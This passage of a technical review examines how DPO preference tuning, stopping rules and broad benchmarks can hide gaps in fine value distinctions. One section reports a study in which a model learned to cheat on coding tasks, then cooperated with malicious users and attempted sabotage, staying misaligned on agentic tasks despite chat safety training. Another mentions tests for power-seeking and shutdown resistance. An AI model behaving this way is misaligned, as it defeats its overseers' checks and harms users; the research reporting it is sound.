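| 1 | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 7.9% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 3.8% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |

In the first step, D loses only 0.8 percentage points because its probability was already very low. A gains 10.3 points, nearly all of them from B and C, which training never pushed down directly. This shift is called the squeezing effect. If the rejected token were A, the most likely one, the effect would not occur, and the same step would lower A to 59.5% and raise B to 28.0% and C to 11.3%.

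DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the effect. If B were the chosen token and D the rejected one after the same words, a combined step would raise B from 20% to about 41%. But the two responses share their preceding words only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, DPO pushes rejected tokens down in contexts where there is no chosen token to push up. The model uses the same parameters for both responses, so the squeeze can spread to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland prove results only for the downward push and leave its interaction with the upward push to future work.

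Their experiments fit the explanation. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then tracked the probabilities of various responses, including paraphrases and unrelated sentences. In the HH-RLHF runs, the chosen response became more likely at first and then less likely. In one eight-epoch run, every type of response they tracked became less likely in the end. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, and this total rose from −113 to −63.

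The most likely token reflects what the model already favoured before DPO, so the squeeze strengthens that tendency whether or not the comparisons support it. This matters for fine distinctions. Suppose B and C begin two good answers that differ only in how fairly they treat someone. After three steps, B is still more likely than C, but together they begin only 5% of responses, down from 29%.

More SFT on the chosen responses before DPO made the squeeze worse, because it left the rejected responses even less likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried SFT on both chosen and rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. They compared the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with one given the usual SFT.

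| Epochs of DPO | Win rate over the usual method, ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new method was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, which suggests that squeezing lowers quality. The size of the effect differs between the two judges, and the test used one small model.

### Training curves from 2026

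He et al. compared DPO with RLHF, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning, on Qwen2.5-7B and the HH-RLHF dataset. As the DPO models moved further from the SFT model, their preference accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but their win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.2, peaked and then fell. Under GRPO, the reward-model score and the win rate both rose throughout the range tested. At small KL divergences from the SFT model, DPO had the higher win rate.

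This shows that a DPO model can get better at judging stored pairs while its own writing gets worse. It is weaker evidence about when to stop a run, because the points on these curves appear to come from runs with different values of beta, not from successive steps of one run. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare training costs, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, so stopping at the peak would have gained only 0.3 percentage points. Another run ended at its peak of 83.1%.

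At large KL divergences, models tuned with the reward-model methods ranked fewer than half of the held-out human preferences correctly, which He and colleagues attribute to exploitation of the reward model's errors. So GRPO's rising win rate doesn't establish that the model was still learning what people prefer.

Their own method, Ultra-DPO, adds a second objective to DPO. The model also writes new responses, and training reinforces those that score well on the model's own reward, which is the same log-probability gain that DPO uses. With a weight of 0.03 on this objective, the win rate reached 87.8% and stayed there. With a weight of 0.05, it reached 86.9% but fell to 54.9% by the end of the run. At that weight, the choice of checkpoint mattered far more than for plain DPO.

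In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked individual DPO runs over several epochs of UltraFeedback. They trained LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters at a beta of 0.1 and measured the win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 after each epoch. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates.

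The comparison is somewhat biased against evaluation loss, because Barla and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, so no other selection rule could have beaten it. They also used only one random seed. Still, the result agrees with the weak relation between loss and win rate in the older Pythia experiments.

The mismatch may arise because the loss penalises badly misranked pairs heavily. When a pair's margin rises from 0.5 to 1, its loss falls by 0.16. When a misranked pair's margin drops from −1 to −4, its loss rises by 2.7, enough to cancel that improvement on about 17 other pairs. A small group of mislabelled or unusual pairs can therefore raise the average loss while the model is still improving on most of the data.

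Barla and colleagues' remedy, PEPO, trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns, so a response becomes likely only if every model gives it a high probability. With enough models, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping. But this method may make rare distinctions harder to learn. If only a few pairs teach a particular value, they may all end up in one model's share of the data, and the other models' low probabilities would then override what it learned. Barla and colleagues found that using too many models lowered the win rate, which they attribute to each model having less data.

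*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) gives an example of a run that lasted too long. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B for customer service with software tools, using only 161 pairs of correct and incorrect actions. Training lasted 100 or 150 steps, which is at least five or seven passes over the data, with the same beta and learning rate. The extra 50 steps raised the average reward margin from 2.83 to 3.93. But the reward for the correct actions, which is positive when they have become more likely than under the reference model, fell from +0.03 to −0.28, and performance on banking tasks fell from 0.07 to 0.01.

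That collapse is a loss of about six of the 97 banking tasks, because the model could do very few of them to begin with. But Tang found the same pattern across 16 configurations. Models did well when the reward for the chosen response stayed positive and forgot earlier skills when it turned negative, even with large margins.

### What each stopping rule can see

Developers can stop a run after a fixed number of epochs or watch one of several measures.

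| Stopping rule | What it tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | How often the model has seen the data | Whether quality has peaked, and what remains unlearned |
| Validation loss | Average fit to held-out pairs | The quality of the responses the model writes |
| Reward margin | How far the chosen response has gained on the rejected one | Falling probability of the chosen response, and rankings that are still wrong |
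| KL budget | Distance from the reference model | What the model changed in moving that far |
| Win rate | A judge's view of the model's responses | Anything the prompts don't test or the judge doesn't notice |

Stopping after a fixed number of epochs takes few resources and is easy to reproduce, but the right number depends on the other settings. One epoch was too long for some of the Pythia models, while the models in Barla and colleagues' tests improved for several epochs.

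Training produces validation loss and the reward margin without extra work, but both depend on responses that the model didn't write and that may have little in common with its own. During Ultra-DPO training, He et al. compared how the model's implicit reward and GPT-5.2 ranked pairs of responses the model had just written. The two agreed on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through the epoch, but on only 54.6% at the end. Validation loss can also reach its minimum while most of the wrong rankings remain uncorrected, as it did in Chen et al.'s Pythia run.

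Tang recommends watching the chosen reward as well as the margin, but a negative chosen reward isn't always a bad sign. In the Pythia summarisation experiments, the win rate improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely. Those models had already been through SFT on such responses, so almost any movement away from the reference model would make those responses less likely on average. A drop in probability is more serious for Tang's chosen responses, which were correct actions the agent had taken itself, than for one of many acceptable summaries.

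A KL budget is useful for comparing runs of the same method, but not different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses uses only about 6 nats. They also note that a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Learning a fine distinction might use hardly any of the budget, but changes in style and length may use it up first.

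Win rate is the only one of these measures that tests what the model writes. Monitoring it during training seems feasible from the timings Barla and colleagues report, although they say it is impossible. Generating and judging a full set of AlpacaEval 2 responses took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of training, so a check after each epoch would add roughly 14% to the time. The greater risk is selecting checkpoints on the same benchmark used to report results, which makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

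None of these rules can detect whether a model has learned a fine distinction unless the validation set tests it, and even then the average loss can obscure the improvement. Suppose that 2% of validation pairs contrast answers that differ only in how they weigh harm to other people. If the loss on those pairs falls from 0.693 to 0.5, the overall average falls by less than 0.004. An equally small rise in loss on the other pairs would cancel that drop, and the run would stop while the model was still learning the distinction.

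The same problem affects win rate. If 2% of AlpacaEval 2's prompts tested the distinction, that would be 16 prompts. Winning all of them instead of half would raise the overall win rate by 1 point, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points that Barla and colleagues report. A developer who cares about a particular distinction needs a separate set of pairs for it, with its own curve. Matching the two responses in each pair for length and style would make it harder for the model to score well through broader improvements. The developer should also check the model's own answers to the same prompts, since it may rank the pairs correctly and still write the kind of answer it ranks lower.

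### Extending a short run without more training

If the model has already started to learn the right things, a developer may be able to strengthen them without further training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues proposed this in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), later retitled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. Their method, ExPO, takes the weights before and after a short preference-tuning run and continues in the same direction:

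$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{initial}}).$$

If a weight went from 1.00 to 1.02 during training and $\alpha$ is 0.5, ExPO moves it to 1.03. This takes no gradient steps, but the developer has to find a good $\alpha$, for example by scoring outputs with a reward model.

In controlled experiments, a DPO model that had completed only 20% of its training steps outperformed the fully trained model once ExPO was applied to the partially trained one. ExPO also improved existing open models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The paper's first version describes the short runs as using 10% or 20% of the preference data, while the later abstract refers to 20% of the steps. In a single epoch these are nearly the same, so the short run also missed most of the preference pairs.

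A simplified case shows why such a small part of the run can be enough. If the model's logits depend linearly on its weights, extrapolation multiplies every change in log-odds by $1+\alpha$. At the optimum, this has the same effect as dividing beta by $1+\alpha$. In the earlier example, where two responses' rewards differ by 0.05 and beta is 0.1, the optimum multiplies their odds by only 1.6. Extrapolation with an $\alpha$ of 1 would increase this to 2.7. ExPO can therefore strengthen a fine distinction that the model has learned but expresses weakly.

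Extrapolation also strengthens the broad distinctions. A reward difference of 0.5 already multiplies the odds by 148, and the same extrapolation would increase this to about 22,000. If the short run also taught the model to write longer answers, extrapolation would make them longer still. A large $\alpha$ can therefore overoptimise a model without any further training.

Extrapolation and training have different effects on distinctions that the model learns slowly. In the earlier example from the simplified model of DPO, behaviour A's classes are four times as far apart as behaviour B's. Suppose the run stops when A's margin reaches 2.

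| | Margin on A | Margin on B |
|---|---|---|
| Run stopped early | 2 | 0.25 |
| ExPO with $\alpha = 1$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| Training until B reaches 2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| ExPO until B reaches 2 ($\alpha \approx 7$) | 16 | 2 |

During training, the gradient from A's pairs shrinks as their margin grows, so B catches up. ExPO keeps the ratio between the two margins fixed at its value when training stopped. Bringing B to a margin of 2 would therefore require raising A's margin far beyond what the comparisons required. A real model's outputs don't depend linearly on its weights, so such a large step could easily damage other abilities.

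If B's margin is still zero when training stops, no value of $\alpha$ will change it. If the early updates for A have pushed B's margin below zero, ExPO makes it worse, whereas further training would eventually have reversed the decline. The difference between two sets of weights can't supply the information in pairs that the model has not yet learned from.

A model extrapolated with ExPO could therefore have a higher win rate than a fully trained one and still have gaps in what it has learned. The short run may have found most of the direction that improves general answer quality, while the full run may have overfitted or overoptimised. To find out whether ExPO also recovers fine distinctions, researchers would need to compare the short run, the extrapolated model and the full run on preference pairs that the model learns late in the full run.

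## What benchmark scores show and what they hide

A short run can score as well as a full run on a broad benchmark without learning everything the full run did, if few of the benchmark's prompts depend on what it missed.

### How a large gain shrinks in the total

A hypothetical test has 805 prompts, the same number as AlpacaEval 2, and each answer is marked right or wrong. About 40 of the prompts, or 5%, depend on fine distinctions. An early checkpoint gets 55% of those right and a later one gets 85%, while both get 95% of the other prompts right. The total score rises from 93.0% to 94.5%. A score $p$ on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the difference between two independent scores like these has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Two equally good models would differ by 1.5 points or more by chance about one time in five.

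| Prompts that turn on fine distinctions | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of 805 | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.6 points | 0.5 |
| 5% of 805 | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.5 points | 1.2 |
| 15% of 805 | 89.0% | 93.5% | 4.5 points | 3.2 |
| The same 40 prompts, scored alone | 55% | 85% | 30 points | 3.1 |

If 15% of a benchmark's prompts test the improved behavior, the gain would be hard to miss. If only 5% do, the benchmark would need about 2,100 prompts for the gain to reach two standard errors, although 40 of the relevant prompts are enough when scored separately. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are usually much closer to 50% than in this example, and the sampling error there can be twice as large.

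These figures assume that the two checkpoints make unrelated mistakes. Checkpoints from one run agree on most prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt can detect smaller differences. If they disagreed on only 15 of the 765 ordinary prompts, chance would typically shift the total by about four prompts, and a gain of 12 would be well outside that range. But published results rarely include answers to individual prompts, and readers can't tell from the total which prompts produced a gain of 1.5 points, even if the gain is reliable.

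### Nearly the same score from a third of the data

In *Decomposing the Delta*, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 60% on a group of hard mathematics benchmarks after training on 16,500 preference pairs. A language model had rated every solution on five aspects of its reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on only the 5,000 pairs whose two solutions differed most in their ratings on one aspect gave a score within 0.65 points of the full set's, whichever aspect was used. Even training on 1,000 pairs raised the model's score by up to 2.3 points.

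In another of the paper's experiments, benchmark scores gave little indication of whether the preference data had favoured right or wrong answers. The team built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers as chosen and rejected. The untuned model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and the four tuned models scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training helped slightly even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is correct.

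When the team used stronger models to write the chosen solutions, the gap in step-by-step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on coding and other sciences rose steadily. Testing only on mathematics, the subject of the training data, would have missed most of the benefit.

These results all concern reasoning and selected pairs, so they are weak evidence about values or about an early checkpoint of an ordinary run. Qi, Xu and Jin's result on general preference data is more relevant, since training on a random tenth of the pairs gave a win rate close to that from training on the full dataset.

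### Averages over pairs that move in opposite directions

A benchmark total can also stay level because gains cancel losses. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* tracked individual preference pairs while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on one objective and then another. On a safety dataset, the model was trained first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. During harmlessness training, its average reward margin on helpfulness pairs nearly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of those pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

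The average margin can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1 and three have a margin of −0.3, for an average of 0.61. Later, six pairs have a margin of 2.5 and four have −0.7. The average is now 1.22, but the model gets one more pair wrong and does worse on the three it already got wrong.

A model trained on UltraFeedback first learned to follow instructions, then went through a second stage on honesty. The second stage raised its accuracy on the instruction pairs from 85.1% to 87.8%, but its preference for the chosen response weakened on about a fifth of them. The researchers also sorted the pairs by how strongly the model had preferred the chosen response after the first stage. The gap in log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses grew by 0.81 in the most confident quarter and by only 0.11 in the least confident. With the stages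 reversed, the figures were 1.03 and 0.02. Most of the increase in the average gap therefore came from pairs on which the model was already confident.

Sorting pairs this way can mislead because pairs with unusually high scores at one stage tend to score lower at the next by chance alone. This may explain part of the drop the study found among confident pairs on HH-RLHF, but it can't explain the UltraFeedback result, where the confident pairs gained most. The study used one model, LoRA and a single random seed. Its training data also changed between checkpoints, so it doesn't directly compare a short run with a long one.

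Averages over different behaviours can also hide changes in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues break social sycophancy down into parts. Between SFT and the final model, SmolLM3 became less likely to validate the user when answering open-ended questions (80.9% to 74.2%) but more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem (91.3% to 95.2%).

### Surface features that pass the usual test

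If better answers tend to be longer in both the training data and the test, a model that has learned to prefer length will score well on both. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO learns such a preference. In their simplified model, the reward margin is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Some features, such as accuracy, determine real quality, while the ones they call spurious, such as length, are only correlated with it.

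Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, $\mu$ the average of $\Delta\phi$ over the data, and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training, then while the margins are small the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta .$$

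The first step is therefore proportional to $\mu$, and training settles where $\Sigma\tilde\theta = (2/\beta)\mu$. Both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from it makes their estimates more precise but leads to the same weights. Moya and colleagues confirmed this in a small neural network. When they reversed the link between spurious features and quality at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25% however many training pairs they added.

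The same equation bears on early stopping. Suppose that quality and length are the only features, each with a mean squared difference of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If people judge by quality alone, the chosen responses are still longer on average, because length goes along with quality. Let $\mu$ be 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for length. Solving the equation over time gives these weights, multiplied by beta, where time is the number of steps times the learning rate times $\beta^2/4$:

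| Time | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | near 0 | near 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| End | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The model first learns to prefer length, then unlearns this preference as its weight on quality accounts for more of the labels. If training stops early, the model still prefers length, and an ordinary test would hardly reveal this because length and quality are still correlated in the test data.

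Longer training doesn't help if people reward length for its own sake. If $\mu$ is 0.2 for both features, both weights settle at 0.27. Moya and colleagues prove that DPO will generally give spurious features some weight if they differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if they correlate with quality. The table shows an exception, which arises whenever the quality features fully explain the labels. Their claim that more data cannot help therefore applies when the spurious feature predicts something about the labels that the quality features don't.

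The team tested a language model on made-up hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and lobby size only correlated with the answer. The team trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with added ties, which are pairs of equally good hotels with very different spurious details.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
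|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two models are indistinguishable on a test set like the training data. Training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features because each tie gets a randomly chosen winner. A model that prefers the hotel with the larger lobby will be wrong on half of the ties, so it minimizes its average loss on them by giving both hotels the same reward. In the simplified model, if a quarter of the data are ties and their spurious differences have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs, the weight on spurious features falls to at most 37.5% of its former value.

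### Choosing ties, and what a tie can erase

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) showed that ties differ greatly in their effect. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, training on the tie changes nothing. For a tie with margin $m$, the expected reduction in reliance on spurious features is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a margin of 2 has about 76 times the effect of a margin of 0.2. The researchers therefore rank candidate ties by the size of their margin in a model already trained with DPO. This ranking requires no gradients.

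They tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the correlations reversed at test time. On the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, they added more emojis to safe answers than to unsafe ones during training, and selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. The researchers could construct the ties themselves in both tasks, and they leave open how to find reliable ties in natural preference data and how many to use.

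This is a serious limitation for fine distinctions of value, because a tie teaches the model to ignore whatever separates the two responses. If the equally rated answers to "How have you been?" in Pang and colleagues' data were used as a tie, they would train the model to ignore whether an AI presents itself as having a life like a person's. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, raised a similar concern, and the person who replied accepted that ties can't take a model beyond the best available judgment of which answers are equally good.

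Pairs written by only two models have a particularly regular kind of spurious feature. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets where a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one every rejected response. If the larger model uses a feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

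$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r| .$$

If the chosen responses come from a model that puts headings in 80% of its answers and the rejected ones from a model that does so in 40%, headings alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this. Using responses from many models can lower the figure, because the model that uses more headings then sometimes writes the rejected response.

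DPO on the original data, written by many models and ranked by a language model, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet reward margins and accuracy on the pairs during training were higher with only two models, so the benchmarks revealed a problem that the training measures did not. Broad benchmarks can therefore detect a shortcut that damages many answers, but they would still miss one that damages only a few.

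### Finer tests for reward models

Two benchmarks are designed to separate substance from style more directly. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content when the style varies, across chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones. The original evaluation included nearly 40 reward models, and even the best had difficulty scoring above chance on the Hard comparisons.

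Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, studied a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then reweighted the pairs to reduce the model's reliance on style and retrained it.

| Test | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
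| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The overall score changed by half a point, while the Easy score fell by 14 points and the Hard score rose by 14. The original reward model did worse than guessing on Hard, so it often chose by style when style and correctness conflicted. A developer who saw only the overall score would think the two reward models were much the same.

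Even the Easy and Hard totals did not show a failure on harmless requests that merely sound unsafe, where accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The new weights had suppressed these pairs because they seemed to reward length, but in these cases the longer answer really was better. Restoring the pairs' normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and slightly raised the Hard score.

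The team used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard probably overstates the gain to expect elsewhere. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it is a weaker check than a test they hadn't used.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Part of the drop comes from the format, since each case outside the ties category has one chosen response and three rejected ones. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that wins 85% of them would rank the chosen response above all three rejected ones only 61% of the time. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate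 strongly with performance in later use.

Neither benchmark has a category for two accurate answers that weigh people's interests differently, which leaves a gap in how they test fine values. The subtle differences in RM-Bench are mostly errors, such as a wrong step in a calculation. Both benchmarks also score fixed responses rather than a model's own writing.

### Equal scores, unequal stability

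Two models can also express a value equally often but differ in how easily that value can be changed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. A model's score was the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority. They then tried to change the answers of trained Llama-3.1-8B models, either by intervening while the models answered or by altering their weights.

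Of the models that leaned Republican at the end of training, some already leaned that way after the first stage and others were neutral. An intervention called Override changed 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. The stronger of two changes to the weights altered 20% and 36% of answers, respectively.

The models that had been neutral had spent less of their training on Republican answers, so a value may be easier to change when a model has had less training towards it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Republican-leaning group included every model scoring below 0.4, and those trained on Republican answers in both stages may have ended up further from the middle. The runs also used different data, so none was a shorter version of another.

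### Good behaviour in chat, misalignment in agentic tasks

In the clearest case of a misleadingly good test result, the tests left out the situations where the model still misbehaved. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. After RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it takes actions with tools.

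The narrow range of training prompts explains the problems in agentic behaviour better than too little training does. If the run had merely been too short, the chat tests should have shown problems too, since they covered what the run was teaching. Using more diverse prompts in the safety training was also one of the remedies that worked. Longer training on chat prompts might have had some effect on agentic behaviour, but the preference comparisons contained nothing that directly taught it.

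*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. It suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic settings. When the researchers added their own safety training, the improvement survived later training for helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues found a similar limit with opinions. Models trained on reworded survey questions leaned more strongly to one side on those questions than the training data did. On questions left out of training, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and this shift levelled off once about 70% of the training answers came from one side.

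### The direct test

The obvious experiment would take checkpoints from a single preference-tuning run and score each on both a broad benchmark and a test of fine value distinctions. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Several come close:

| Study | What it followed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Accuracy on held-out pairs and win rate as DPO models moved further from the SFT model | A test of values |
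| Ganguli and colleagues | Bias and discrimination at many steps of RLHF | A broad benchmark at the same steps |
| Yang and colleagues | Several kinds of sycophancy | Checkpoints within a stage |
| Liu and colleagues | Political opinions and their stability | Early and late checkpoints of one run |

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 tasks designed to detect behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Fourteen of the checkpoints came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and only one from DPO, so the series is suited to studying stages of that reinforcement learning rather than stages of preference tuning. With 76 tasks, a rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the test could miss a modest change between neighbouring checkpoints.

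The result from He and colleagues is the most relevant of these, because held-out accuracy kept rising after the win rate peaked. But HH-RLHF mixes clear and subtle comparisons, so the rise doesn't show that the late gains were on the subtle ones.

The experiment would be small by current standards. With about 750 pairs testing the fine distinctions, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% would be two standard errors. The pairs would have to be held out from training, and the model should also answer the same prompts in its own words. If accuracy on the pairs kept rising after the broad score levelled off, stopping early would measurably lower accuracy on the fine distinctions. If it stayed flat to the end of a long run, the data or the objective would be a more likely cause than early stopping.

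The comparison should also include runs that were planned to be short, because their learning rate usually falls sooner than in a long run.
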